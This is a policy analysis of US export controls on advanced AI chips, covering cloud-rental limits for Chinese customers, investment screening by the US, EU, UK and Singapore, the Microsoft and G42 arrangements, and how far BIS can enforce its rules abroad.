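| Question | What the provider can see | How a customer can hide the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The contract, the account and the payments | A shell company signs and pays |
| Where are the users? | The network addresses they log in from | They connect through a virtual private network |
| How much do they use? | The number of chips and hours | They divide the work between accounts or providers |
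| What are they doing? | The pattern of use, and sometimes the data and programs | They encrypt data or rent whole machines that only they can log in to |

Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, but Tan points out that they are technically able to. They can also learn something about a customer's work from how heavily it uses the chips, without reading its data. If 500 chips work together at nearly full load for weeks, the customer is probably training a model, because the load from running a chatbot would rise and fall with demand during the day.

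The pattern of use doesn't show whether a model is a recommender system or a language model, since developers train both. To decide whether a customer qualifies for the exemption, a provider would have to inspect the customer's programs or trust the customer's description of them. The customer could also switch to training a language model a month after the inspection.

Reselling makes customers harder to identify. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents 1,000 of them to a start-up that trains models for a company in Hangzhou. The data centre has a contract only with the cloud company. It can ask for the names of the cloud company's customers, but the start-up may not have told anyone about its client in Hangzhou.

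A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, giving it 7,000 chips, about nine times the limit. No provider would need a licence if it had no other Chinese customers. Connecting the sites to train one model would be slow and might make them "linked", but the company could easily use them for separate experiments or to run finished models. BIS could notice the pattern if every provider reported its large customers, but the rule does not require them to.

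Splitting accounts within one data centre is less useful, because the limit covers all restricted customers together. The provider would also have to miss the connection between the accounts, which might share a payer, a technician or a set of files. Rent is also due every month, so investigators have more payments to trace than after a single purchase of smuggled chips.

### Licences for five countries and the UAE

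The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, regardless of who will use them. BIS says the risk of diversion there is too high. It reviews applications case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates with BIS, according to National Law Review (2026).

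The exception for American-owned recipients, which requires monthly reports from the supplier, does not waive the rule on Chinese customers. A supplier can send 10,000 chips to an American operator in Malaysia without a country licence, but it needs a data-centre licence if it knows that the operator will rent 1,000 of them to Tencent.

The United Arab Emirates gets better terms. Some shipments there need a licence, but A&O Shearman says BIS presumes approval. Holland & Knight adds that transactions involving only preapproved organisations are exempt. The limit on renting to Chinese companies still applies there, because it covers data centres everywhere outside the United States.

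This table shows which licences some new shipments of H100s would need.

| Who receives the chips | Country licence | Data-centre licence |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers | Yes | No |
| American operator in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, but monthly reports | No |
| American operator in Malaysia that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
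| Japanese operator in Japan that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No | Yes |
| Japanese operator in Japan that rents 500 of its 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No | No |
| Operator in Texas that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No | No |

The operator in Texas needs no licence because nobody exports the chips.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS has a fairly strong legal basis for regulating remote access to chips in new shipments. Its rules have long restricted exports for particular end uses, and Tan agrees that it could issue chip export licences with conditions on remote access.

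BIS has a weaker legal case for chips that are already abroad. It relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use. But when a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer, the chips stay in the same place and under the same owner. The law firm WilmerHale points out that BIS may in effect be licensing a service it had previously said was outside its rules, and doubts that existing law clearly allows every part of this.

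The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export-control law to cover remote access. BIS supported the bill, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed the change. The House passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House passed a revised bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. The revised bill had not become law by mid-November.

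BIS also claims, less convincingly, that the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China always covered a data centre if a Chinese company was its main remote user, with more than 50% of its computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. The 50% test has no stated minimum size, so it could cover a site with 16 H100s if a Chinese company rented nine. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centres "contestable". They seem unfair to operators who relied on BIS's published opinions and rented out their chips openly.

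A company would find it hard to challenge the rule in court, because the 2018 law exempts BIS's export controls from most of the usual judicial review. It could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, but a data-centre operator that needs BIS's permission for its next shipment may not want to sue.

### Are the restrictions worth their cost?

Supporters of limits on cloud rentals argue that banning the sale of a chip to a Chinese company makes no sense if the company can still train models on it over a network. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. Closing off rentals could also give Washington more to bargain with when it decides whether to license chips for sale to China.

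Southeast Asia will bear much of the cost. Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market, according to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026). Tan says many have reserved capacity for five to seven years, and operators who built for them may now have to find other tenants. Malaysia is especially exposed because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, though The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports that some sites mainly serve social media and online shopping. The government has still told operators to comply with the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

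The rule is meant to block some of the lost business, but the country licences can also delay operators with no Chinese customers. Lebanon24 reports that an adviser to AI companies in Singapore told The Diplomat that investors may put off decisions when they don't know when the chips will arrive.

Tan argues that such costs could push data centres towards Chinese chips, but notes that Chinese suppliers have few to export. Washington could also lose useful intelligence, because American law lets it collect information about foreign customers from US cloud providers. This objection applies mainly to American cloud providers, which the rule leaves largely free to serve Chinese companies from sites in the United States.

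The low limit will add work for an agency already struggling to check hardware exports. Tan suggested concentrating licence reviews on clusters large enough to train frontier models, which would mean fewer cases. But a higher limit would let companies get more unlicensed computing power by splitting their rentals among providers. If BIS set it at 10,000 H100s, a Chinese company could rent nearly 100,000 from ten providers without any of them needing a licence.

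The rule should work best against large, open contracts like Tencent's. A cluster of 15,000 B200s is hard to hide, and the provider can cut off access at any time, which nobody can do with a smuggled chip in Shenzhen. Small rentals through resellers will be much harder to stop. Some companies that lose access may turn to smugglers because they can no longer rent legally.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from American data centres. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* calls this a remaining loophole, but says the largest American cloud companies are unlikely to risk serving Chinese rivals. Smaller providers may be more willing, and for now BIS has little power to stop them. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate those rentals as well.

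## Can governments see who is investing in chips and data centres?

A data centre full of advanced chips can cost billions of dollars, and in Southeast Asia much of that money comes from abroad. Data-centre investment totalled $9 billion in Thailand and $4 billion in Malaysia in the first three quarters of 2025, according to UN figures cited in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. The investors are much harder to identify. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher in Singapore, told CNA that it is difficult to establish who controls a site because ownership is complex, with private equity firms and pension funds among the owners.

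Official statistics cover most foreign investment but don't name investors. Governments that screen investments do learn names, though only for the deals they review.

### What the statistics record

Statisticians count a stake as foreign direct investment (FDI) if the investor has at least 10% of the votes in a company in another country. They generally count smaller stakes as portfolio investment. Most published FDI figures are based on the immediate investor, the foreign company that holds the shares directly. The ultimate investor is the person or company at the top of the ownership chain that nobody else controls.

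The immediate investor is often a special-purpose company, which has few or no staff and exists to hold shares, borrow money or pass money on. Economists call a country that hosts many such companies a conduit.

Damgaard, Elkjaer and Johannesen (2020) tried to measure this "phantom" investment in *What Is Real and What Is Not in the Global FDI Network?* Some rich countries report investment in special-purpose companies separately. For other countries, they estimated it from the ratio of foreign investment to the size of the economy, which is unusually high in conduit countries. They found that empty shells received around 40% of the world's FDI. Johannesen puts this investment in shells at almost $15 trillion in 2017.

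*The Rise of Phantom FDI in Tax Havens* (2019) reports that Luxembourg and the Netherlands hosted nearly half of phantom foreign direct investment. Eight more places brought the share to 85%, according to Tax Journal's *New study exposes phantom foreign direct investment*. The eight include the Cayman Islands and three places that feature in the Megaspeed case: Hong Kong, Singapore and the British Virgin Islands. The estimate covers every industry and predates the AI boom, so the share for data centres could be quite different.

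### One data centre in seven countries' figures

Suppose a fund registered in the Cayman Islands spends $1 billion on a data centre in Malaysia. The fund owns a Cayman company, which owns a Singaporean company, which owns the data centre. A firm in California manages the fund as its general partner. The money comes from four limited partners, investors who supply capital but don't run the fund: a Canadian pension fund (40%), an Abu Dhabi state fund (30%), a Chinese insurer (20%) and an American university (10%).

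| Country | Investment coming in | Investment going out |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | $1 billion from Singapore | None |
| Singapore | $1 billion from the Cayman Islands | $1 billion to Malaysia |
| Cayman Islands | $1 billion from the four partners' countries | $1 billion to Singapore |
| Canada | None | $400 million to the Cayman Islands |
| United Arab Emirates | None | $300 million to the Cayman Islands |
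| China | None | $200 million to the Cayman Islands |
| United States | None | $100 million to the Cayman Islands |

The outward investments add up to $3 billion, although the data centre cost $1 billion. The partners' countries may record the partners' shares as portfolio investment, because limited partners usually have no vote. China's statistics would combine the insurer's $200 million with all other Chinese money in the Cayman Islands, so nobody could connect the insurer's money to Malaysia.

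Figures by ultimate investor would not reveal the insurer either. No partner controls the fund, so Malaysian statisticians would probably attribute the whole $1 billion to the United States, where the manager is, or to the Cayman Islands. That is useful for BIS's headquarters test, which also looks for a controlling parent, but less useful to a government that wants to know who profits from the data centre or who might put pressure on the fund's manager.

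### When must a foreign investor tell Washington?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, screens foreign investment in American businesses. It can review any deal that gives a foreigner control. It can also review smaller investments in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to technical information that isn't public.

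Most filings are voluntary, but investors must file for certain deals with companies that make or develop critical technology, which includes many export-controlled chips. They must also file when a foreign government owns at least 49% of an investor that is buying at least 25% of a sensitive business.

These rules cover chip designers better than data centres. A company that designs an advanced chip is clearly developing critical technology, but one that only runs Nvidia's chips is not. CFIUS also generally has no authority when a foreign company builds a data centre from scratch instead of buying a business, unless the land is near a military base or another sensitive site.

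CFIUS (2026) reports that it handled 207 full notices and 140 declarations, a shorter type of filing, in 2025. Only 51 of the declarations were mandatory. Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components accounted for 21 of the 347 filings, and companies in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting accounted for eight, together about 8%. This share is only a rough measure of investment in chips and data centres, because CFIUS counts refiled deals again and may class some data-centre owners as property companies.

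A full notice gives CFIUS much more information than a company register would. The investor must provide an ownership chart up to its ultimate parent and personal details of individuals who own 5% or more of the investor or that parent. CFIUS said in 2023 that it could also ask about limited partners, even if the fund had promised them confidentiality. Torres Trade Law's *Treasury Announces CFIUS Enforcement Blitz* (2024) describes a $1.25 million penalty for five false statements about a deal's funding sources and related agreements. The maximum was then $250,000 per statement, and the Treasury has since raised it to $5 million.

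Investment funds can often avoid filing at all. If the fund in the Malaysian example bought an American data-centre company instead, its manager would be American, so there might be no foreign buyer to review. The Chinese insurer could even sit on the fund's advisory board. Under eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*, its stake would not be a covered investment as long as:

- an American general partner has sole charge of the fund;
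- neither the insurer nor the advisory board can control investment decisions;
- the insurer cannot dismiss the manager or set its pay on its own;
- the insurer gets no access to non-public technical information, board rights or say in the business's important decisions.

The size of the insurer's stake is not on this list. The mandatory rule for foreign governments has a similar gap. For a fund, it counts only the government's share of the general partner, so a state fund could supply 90% of a private fund's money without triggering the rule.

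This is a sensible way to regulate control, since a passive investor cannot order the manager to hand over chips. But it relies on the manager's account of who is passive. A partner that might invest another $500 million in the next fund has influence that does not appear in the contract.

CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes that CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires, so an investor that doesn't file can face a review years later.

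Other governments learn little from this work. The law requires CFIUS to keep secret the information it receives, and even the fact that a company has filed, though CFIUS can share information with allied governments for security reasons. If CFIUS had questioned the fund's partners, officials in Malaysia would probably not know.

### How do the EU, Britain and Singapore compare?

In April 2019, 14 EU countries had no system for screening foreign investment, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. A revised EU regulation, which entered into force on 16 July 2026, will require every member state to have one (Wolters Kluwer, *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation*, 2026). It does not apply until 17 January 2028, so investors still face 27 sets of national rules.

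Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) lists AI and digital infrastructure among the sectors that all member states will have to screen. The new regulation also covers foreign investors that buy through an EU subsidiary, such as a Chinese company that sets up a firm in Luxembourg to buy a data-centre operator in Germany. Each country still makes its own decisions, but member states share information about risky cases. Under the 2019 regulation, that information already includes who the ultimate investor is and where the funding comes from.

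Since January 2022, Britain's National Security and Investment Act has required a buyer to notify the government before its stake passes 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes in a company active in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. The rules apply to British buyers too, so a foreign investor can't avoid them by using a British front company. A deal that needed approval and went ahead without it is legally void.

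Singapore screens far fewer companies. Its Significant Investments Review Act of 2024 applies mainly to companies the government has designated as critical. The first nine, named in May 2024, were mostly in energy, defence and logistics. Anyone who reaches a 5% stake in a designated company must notify the government, and needs approval to reach 12%, 25% or 50%. The government can also review a deal involving a company it hasn't designated, within two years of the deal, if that company has acted against national security.

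| Place | When investors must file | Limited partners | How long authorities can review an unfiled deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Certain critical-technology deals; large foreign-government stakes in sensitive businesses | Usually exempt if passive and the fund has an American manager | No limit |
| EU, from January 2028 | Investments in listed sectors, with details set by each country | Depends on national law | At least 15 months, and up to five years |
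| UK | Stakes above 25%, 50% or 75% in 17 areas | Small partners usually have nothing to file | Five years; longer if filing was mandatory |
| Singapore | Stakes from 5% in designated companies | No separate rule | Two years for other companies |

The EU periods come from Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026).

The sale of Megaspeed to Tan Yong Pong in late 2023 shows why it matters which companies a country chooses to screen. Singapore's screening law did not exist then, but even under the current law, the buyer of a similar company would not have to file anything unless the government had designated that company. Singapore could designate companies that own more than a certain number of advanced chips, which would give it ownership information without screening every technology start-up.

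### Screening money that leaves the country

Since 2 January 2025 the US Treasury has also controlled some American investment in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Its Outbound Investment Security Program covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. It is meant to stop Americans from providing money, and the expertise and contacts that often come with it, to companies that could strengthen China's military or surveillance.

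The Treasury does not normally review deals in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains that some investments are prohibited and others require only a notification. The American investor has to work out which rule applies, usually files any notification within 30 days after the deal closes, and can face a penalty for getting it wrong.

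The current rules for AI depend on the system's purpose and on how much computation was used to train it. An American may not invest in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of its theoretical speed would take about a month to perform that many. The investor must notify the Treasury if the model was trained with more than 10²³ operations. Lower limits apply to models trained mainly on biological data, and models for military or mass-surveillance use can be covered regardless of how much computation was used to train them.

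The programme covers more than buying shares. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) lists loans that convert into shares or give the lender similar rights, new facilities in China, joint ventures, and stakes in foreign funds that are likely to invest in restricted Chinese companies. But it has large exceptions. Americans can buy publicly traded shares, including those of Alibaba, which develops some of China's leading AI models. A limited partner is exempt if it commits no more than $2 million to a fund, or if the fund promises by contract not to use the partner's money for restricted deals (CustomsMobile). For example, an American pension fund can put $500 million into an Asian fund that backs Chinese AI companies, as long as the manager keeps the pension fund's money out of restricted deals.

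The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, or about five a month, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The low number could mean that Americans have largely stopped investing in these companies, that most deals fall under an exception or that some investors don't file.

In July 2026 the Treasury fined the American company Amidi $200,000 because its Chinese fund had invested $92,478 in a Shanghai robotics and AI company without notifying the Treasury. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) reports that the Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring, and that the investment itself seems to have been legal. Finding such a small deal is encouraging, but one case is little evidence of how many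 officials miss.

### The COINS Act and its rules

Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in December 2025, when it passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act with the annual defence bill. The act adds supercomputing, other high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered. It also extends the restrictions to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, who has since lost power. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue the new rules (Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules*).

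The Treasury published its proposal in October 2026 and will take comments until 7 December. The proposal would drop the computing thresholds for AI and prohibit investment in a covered company that develops any AI system. This would ban American investment in most Chinese AI companies, according to Torys' *Retooled US Outbound Investment Rules Under The COINS Act* (2026). Akin says it would also cover companies that build on someone else's model, for example by turning it into an agent. Such a broad ban would at least be easier to apply, because investors would no longer have to find out how many operations a private Chinese company used for training, which the company may not want to disclose.

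The proposal also widens the ownership test, which currently looks mostly at shares and votes, with a threshold of 50%. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026), a company would also count as Chinese if it were "subject to direction or control" by a Chinese person or company. This would include control by contract, which BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule does not cover, but investors would have to read more contracts.

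Neither version would reveal much about data centres outside China. Suppose an American fund buys a Malaysian data centre company and rents all its chips to a company in Hangzhou. The Malaysian company would still not be Chinese-owned, and renting its chips would not normally give the Hangzhou company the power to direct it. The outbound rules would probably not apply, so the US government would have to rely on its chip licences.

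Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) says the proposal keeps most of the exceptions for passive investors. The Congressional Research Service asks whether such exceptions let American money support Chinese technology with military uses. They probably do, but a limited partner brings little of the expertise that the programme mainly targets.

In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their investors' deals in chips, AI and quantum technology outside the EU, going back to 2021, and report their findings by 30 June 2026. The recommendation is not binding and does not require investors to file anything.

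### Microsoft and G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It once had close business ties to China. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. The following month, G42's chief executive told the Financial Times that the company had sold its Chinese investments.

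In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments in what Microsoft called a binding agreement. The New York Times reported that G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and to use Microsoft's cloud services. Washington thus used an American company's shareholding to gain some influence over a foreign buyer of chips.

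| Subject | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | $1.5 billion, a minority stake and a board seat | The percentage and any veto rights |
| Chinese ties | G42's statement that it sold its investments; reports that it would remove equipment | A full list of buyers; proof of removal |
| Security assurances | That a binding agreement exists, and its general aims | The full text and inspection results |
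| Chips | Quantities in some licences | Serial numbers, exact sites and most licence conditions |

G42's sale of its Chinese investments shows why the buyer's identity matters. Press reports in 2024 said that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, had taken over the fund that held them. If so, G42 could truthfully say that it no longer owned the investments, even though a company linked to its chairman now held them.

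Microsoft has published more about its chips than most companies do. In November 2025 it said that earlier licences had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, and that licences issued that September allowed another 60,400. The combined total is about 27,000 H100e. The chips were for Microsoft's own data centres, so the company could control access to them.

Later that month the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. If each counts as one B300, that is about 87,500 H100e, more than three times the amount in Microsoft's licences. The department said approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. Outsiders can therefore see that Washington came to trust G42 with far more computing power, but not what G42 had done to gain that trust.

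The UAE also invests in American data centres. In May 2025 it promised to build or finance sites in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home with American technology. One of its main investors is MGX, an Abu Dhabi company founded by G42 and the state fund Mubadala. In October 2025 MGX and a group that includes BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. The announcement did not include MGX's share.

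CFIUS reports that UAE investors filed 61 notices from 2023 to 2025, more than investors from any other country except China and Japan, but it does not name the deals. Its study of 13 acquisitions by investors from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait in 2025 found a public price for only three.

### Leases, loans and joint ventures

A company can get computing power, or influence over a data centre, without owning a reportable share of it. In October 2025, for example, Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, an American investment firm, to build the $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%, but Meta will lease the whole site. An ownership database would list Blue Owl as the majority owner, and only the lease would show that Meta has all the capacity.

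Chips can have a separate owner as well. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that a special-purpose company would raise about $20 billion, including up to $12.5 billion in debt, to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to Elon Musk's xAI for five years. Nobody has suggested that either arrangement was meant to evade export controls, and both companies are American. But a Chinese company could use the same structure abroad, leasing all the computing power from chips owned by investors from several countries. BIS's remote-access rule now covers large arrangements of this kind, if BIS learns about the lease.

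Private credit, or loans from investment funds instead of banks, is even harder to see. Suppose the owners of the Malaysian data centre invest only $300 million and borrow the other $700 million from a credit fund in London. Malaysia's FDI figures would show $300 million from Singapore. Statisticians would record the loan in a separate category, as coming from Britain, and would not know who had invested in the fund.

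The lender would own none of the shares but could have a lot of power. Loan agreements often require the lender's consent before the borrower sells equipment or takes on more debt, and a lender can take over the assets if the borrower defaults. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex was in a similar position in the Megaspeed case.

Screening laws cover few ordinary loans. CFIUS does not treat a loan as an investment just because the lender holds security, though it can intervene when a default is likely to give a foreign lender control. The outbound programme covers loans that give the lender rights like a shareholder's, and the October proposal adds an explicit exception for bank lending. These exemptions are reasonable because governments could not review every business loan, but a government that wants to know who influences a data centre should still ask for its loan agreements.

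Lenders may know more about a data centre than the host government does. Before lending $700 million, a credit fund will normally want to see customer contracts, chip orders and power agreements. Governments could ask lenders for the same documents, much as they already require banks to report suspicious payments.

### The case against wider disclosure

Investors have good commercial reasons for secrecy. A rival that learns about a planned takeover can make its own offer, and a fund's list of partners is valuable to competitors raising money. CFIUS also depends on voluntary filings, and investors might file less if they expected their deals to be reported in the press. These are arguments against publishing the details, but not against giving them to a screening authority or letting it share them confidentially with the host country.

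Business groups also warn that foreign companies will take over the investments Americans give up, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is plausible for a small Chinese start-up, which can raise money from investors in China or the Gulf. Requiring investors to notify the government does much less damage than a ban, since the deal can still go ahead. But the October proposal would replace notifications with a general ban for AI, which would leave the Treasury with fewer reports on what American investors are doing.

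More filings may not help if officials can't read them all. CFIUS found thousands of possible unfiled deals in 2025 and opened inquiries into only 62. Most of the others may have been harmless, but requiring filings for every small fund investment would probably mainly create more work. Governments could instead require only the owners of large chip clusters to name every shareholder, limited partner or lender who supplied at least 10% of the money. In the original example, this would reveal the Chinese insurer. Mr Zhao could still split his money among eleven nominees who each supplied about 9%, so the authorities would also need to ask whether investors were acting together.

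The COINS Act lets the Treasury publish a database of Chinese companies covered by the outbound rules, but the Treasury has not decided whether to create one. A database would spare investors from each doing the same research, and a wrongly listed company could object. But investors might treat any company not in it as safe, though the Treasury could reduce this problem by stating that they must still make their own checks. Chinese developers could also get around the database by setting up new companies, as they can with the Entity List.

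## Who enforces the rules across borders, and with what means?

The United States claims authority over an advanced chip wherever it goes. Avellar and Grunewald quote American agencies' phrase for this principle, "the law follows the goods". But a BIS officer has no power to enter a data centre in Penang, open a rack or demand an invoice without the consent of the Malaysian government and the operator.

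### Where American authority stops

From Washington, BIS can still punish a foreign company by fining it or cutting it off from American goods. A fine works if the company has business to protect, but a small reseller with no American assets can ignore it. The German engineering firm Exyte paid $1.5 million in January 2026 because its Chinese subsidiary had passed controlled equipment to a chip factory on the Entity List.

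Imprisoning suspects who are abroad is harder. The Justice Department has to wait for them to travel or ask another country to extradite them, and extradition treaties normally cover only acts that are crimes in both countries. Selling an H200 to a buyer in Shenzhen without an American licence may not break local law, but lying to the supplier about the sale often does, so local fraud and customs laws matter a great deal to American prosecutors.

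For inspections, BIS relies on end-use checks, which are visits to foreign buyers before or after a shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) describes the procedure. A specialist picks a risky shipment from export and licence records and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer arranges the visit through the American embassy, looks for the goods and recommends one of three ratings:

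- "favorable", if the buyer is using the goods as declared;
- "unfavorable", if there are signs of a violation;
- "unverified", if the officer could not finish the check, for example because the buyer refused access or could not be found.

Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 38 unfavorable, meaning there was evidence of a violation, and 94 unverified, meaning the check was inconclusive.

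BIS cannot force a company to accept a check, but it can restrict trade with companies it has been unable to check. It can put an unverified buyer on its Unverified List, and sellers can then no longer use licence exceptions for that buyer. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can add the company to that list, and after another 60 days it can add the company to the Entity List. *BIS End-Use Checks*, a guide by the law firm Diaz Trade Law, notes that a failed check also restricts what the exporter can ship, so the seller has its own reason to press the customer to cooperate.

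### How far do BIS's money and staff go?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has grown, though slowly for most of its recent history. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while funded positions rose from 403 to 585. The administration requested $303 million for fiscal 2026, according to the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Congress provided $235 million, a 23% increase on the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

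For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. The money would pay for nearly 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more export control officers abroad. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. He said the request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million (Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*).

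Congress has not settled BIS's funding. Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee adopted its version of the wider spending bill in May by 32 votes to 28. The Senate version would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The bill text published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Even the full $450 million would be less than the value of the servers that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants sent to China in about three weeks.

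Sources disagree about how many officers BIS has abroad. In June 2025, Kessler spoke of raising the number from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A congresswoman counted 11 in February 2026 (*US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*). The 2027 budget request starts from 25, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The figure of 25 probably includes posts that BIS has funded but not filled.

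The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. If there were 12 of these officers, each averaged around 135 checks that year, or nearly three a week, along with the travel and paperwork.

That leaves little time to inspect a large data centre thoroughly. Still, Malaysia had only 55 data centres in operation in November 2026. Visiting each one twice would take 110 visits, fewer than the average officer makes in a year, though each visit would take longer than checking a crate of machine parts. A few more officers could improve enforcement considerably if BIS assigned them to AI chips.

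BIS has not published how many checks it devotes to them. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, demanded the results of every check on AI chips or servers in Asia, including any that the Commerce Department had cancelled, according to RedState's *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread That Could Unravel Much* (2026). A 2025 law already requires yearly reports to congressional committees on checks involving companies on the Entity List or the military end-user list (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025). Those reports won't help much with front companies, which usually aren't on either list.

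### What the auditors found

More staff would not fix every enforcement problem. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers 642 post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024, or about one for every 14,600 of the 9.35 million exports in that period. This ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because most exports to China are ordinary goods that don't need inspection.

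More worryingly, 99 of the selected checks were still open in BIS's case system, and nobody had carried out 23 of them. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases the delay kept Chinese companies with bad results off an internal watch list that BIS uses to screen later exports. Managers learned about the problem from the auditors, partly because the system cannot send a reminder when a check is overdue. BIS accepted the recommendations and began following up on the 13 cases.

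The Russia audit found similar problems in how shipments were selected for inspection. Specialists searched millions of shipping records with spreadsheets and manual queries. One looked at transactions up to a year old, another went back five years, and most did not know or use BIS's own targeting guidelines. An extra officer in Singapore will not help if the wrong shipments are selected.

Investigations are slow as well. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus in the period the auditors reviewed and had closed seven. A case generally takes four to five years and must be brought within five, so a smuggler can escape one by delaying investigators for a few months. David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, has made what seems a modest request to Congress to extend the limit to ten years.

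### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

BIS therefore depends on host governments, whose laws differ.

| Place | What local law can punish | Extradition treaty with the US | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Deceiving a supplier or customs | Yes | Breaking an American licence rule is not in itself an offence |
| Malaysia | Sending US AI chips out without a permit | Yes | The exporter can declare something else |
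| Taiwan | Exporting controlled technology without a permit | No | Officials cannot follow a server after a lawful export |
| Mainland China | Smuggling past Chinese customs | No | Buying restricted American chips is legal |

Singapore enforces United Nations sanctions and its own controls, but not other countries' unilateral measures. In practice, the government has prosecuted people for lying. Its ministries said in November 2026 that they "do not condone" companies using their links with Singapore to evade foreign export controls, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

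In February 2025 Singapore charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national, Li Ming, with fraud. Prosecutors accuse them of misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would receive their servers, in transactions worth about $390 million. The servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips, went on to Malaysia, and police could not say whether they stayed there. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

Prosecutors asked for more time in 2025 because they were waiting for evidence from abroad. Press coverage in November 2026 still described Li as charged.

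Charging fraud lets Singapore prosecute without taking a position on American policy towards China. But prosecutors need a supplier that was deceived and is willing to provide evidence, and Singapore has complained of limited cooperation from Super Micro in its Megaspeed inquiry. If a supplier knows the servers are going to China, a false end-user statement may not have deceived anyone.

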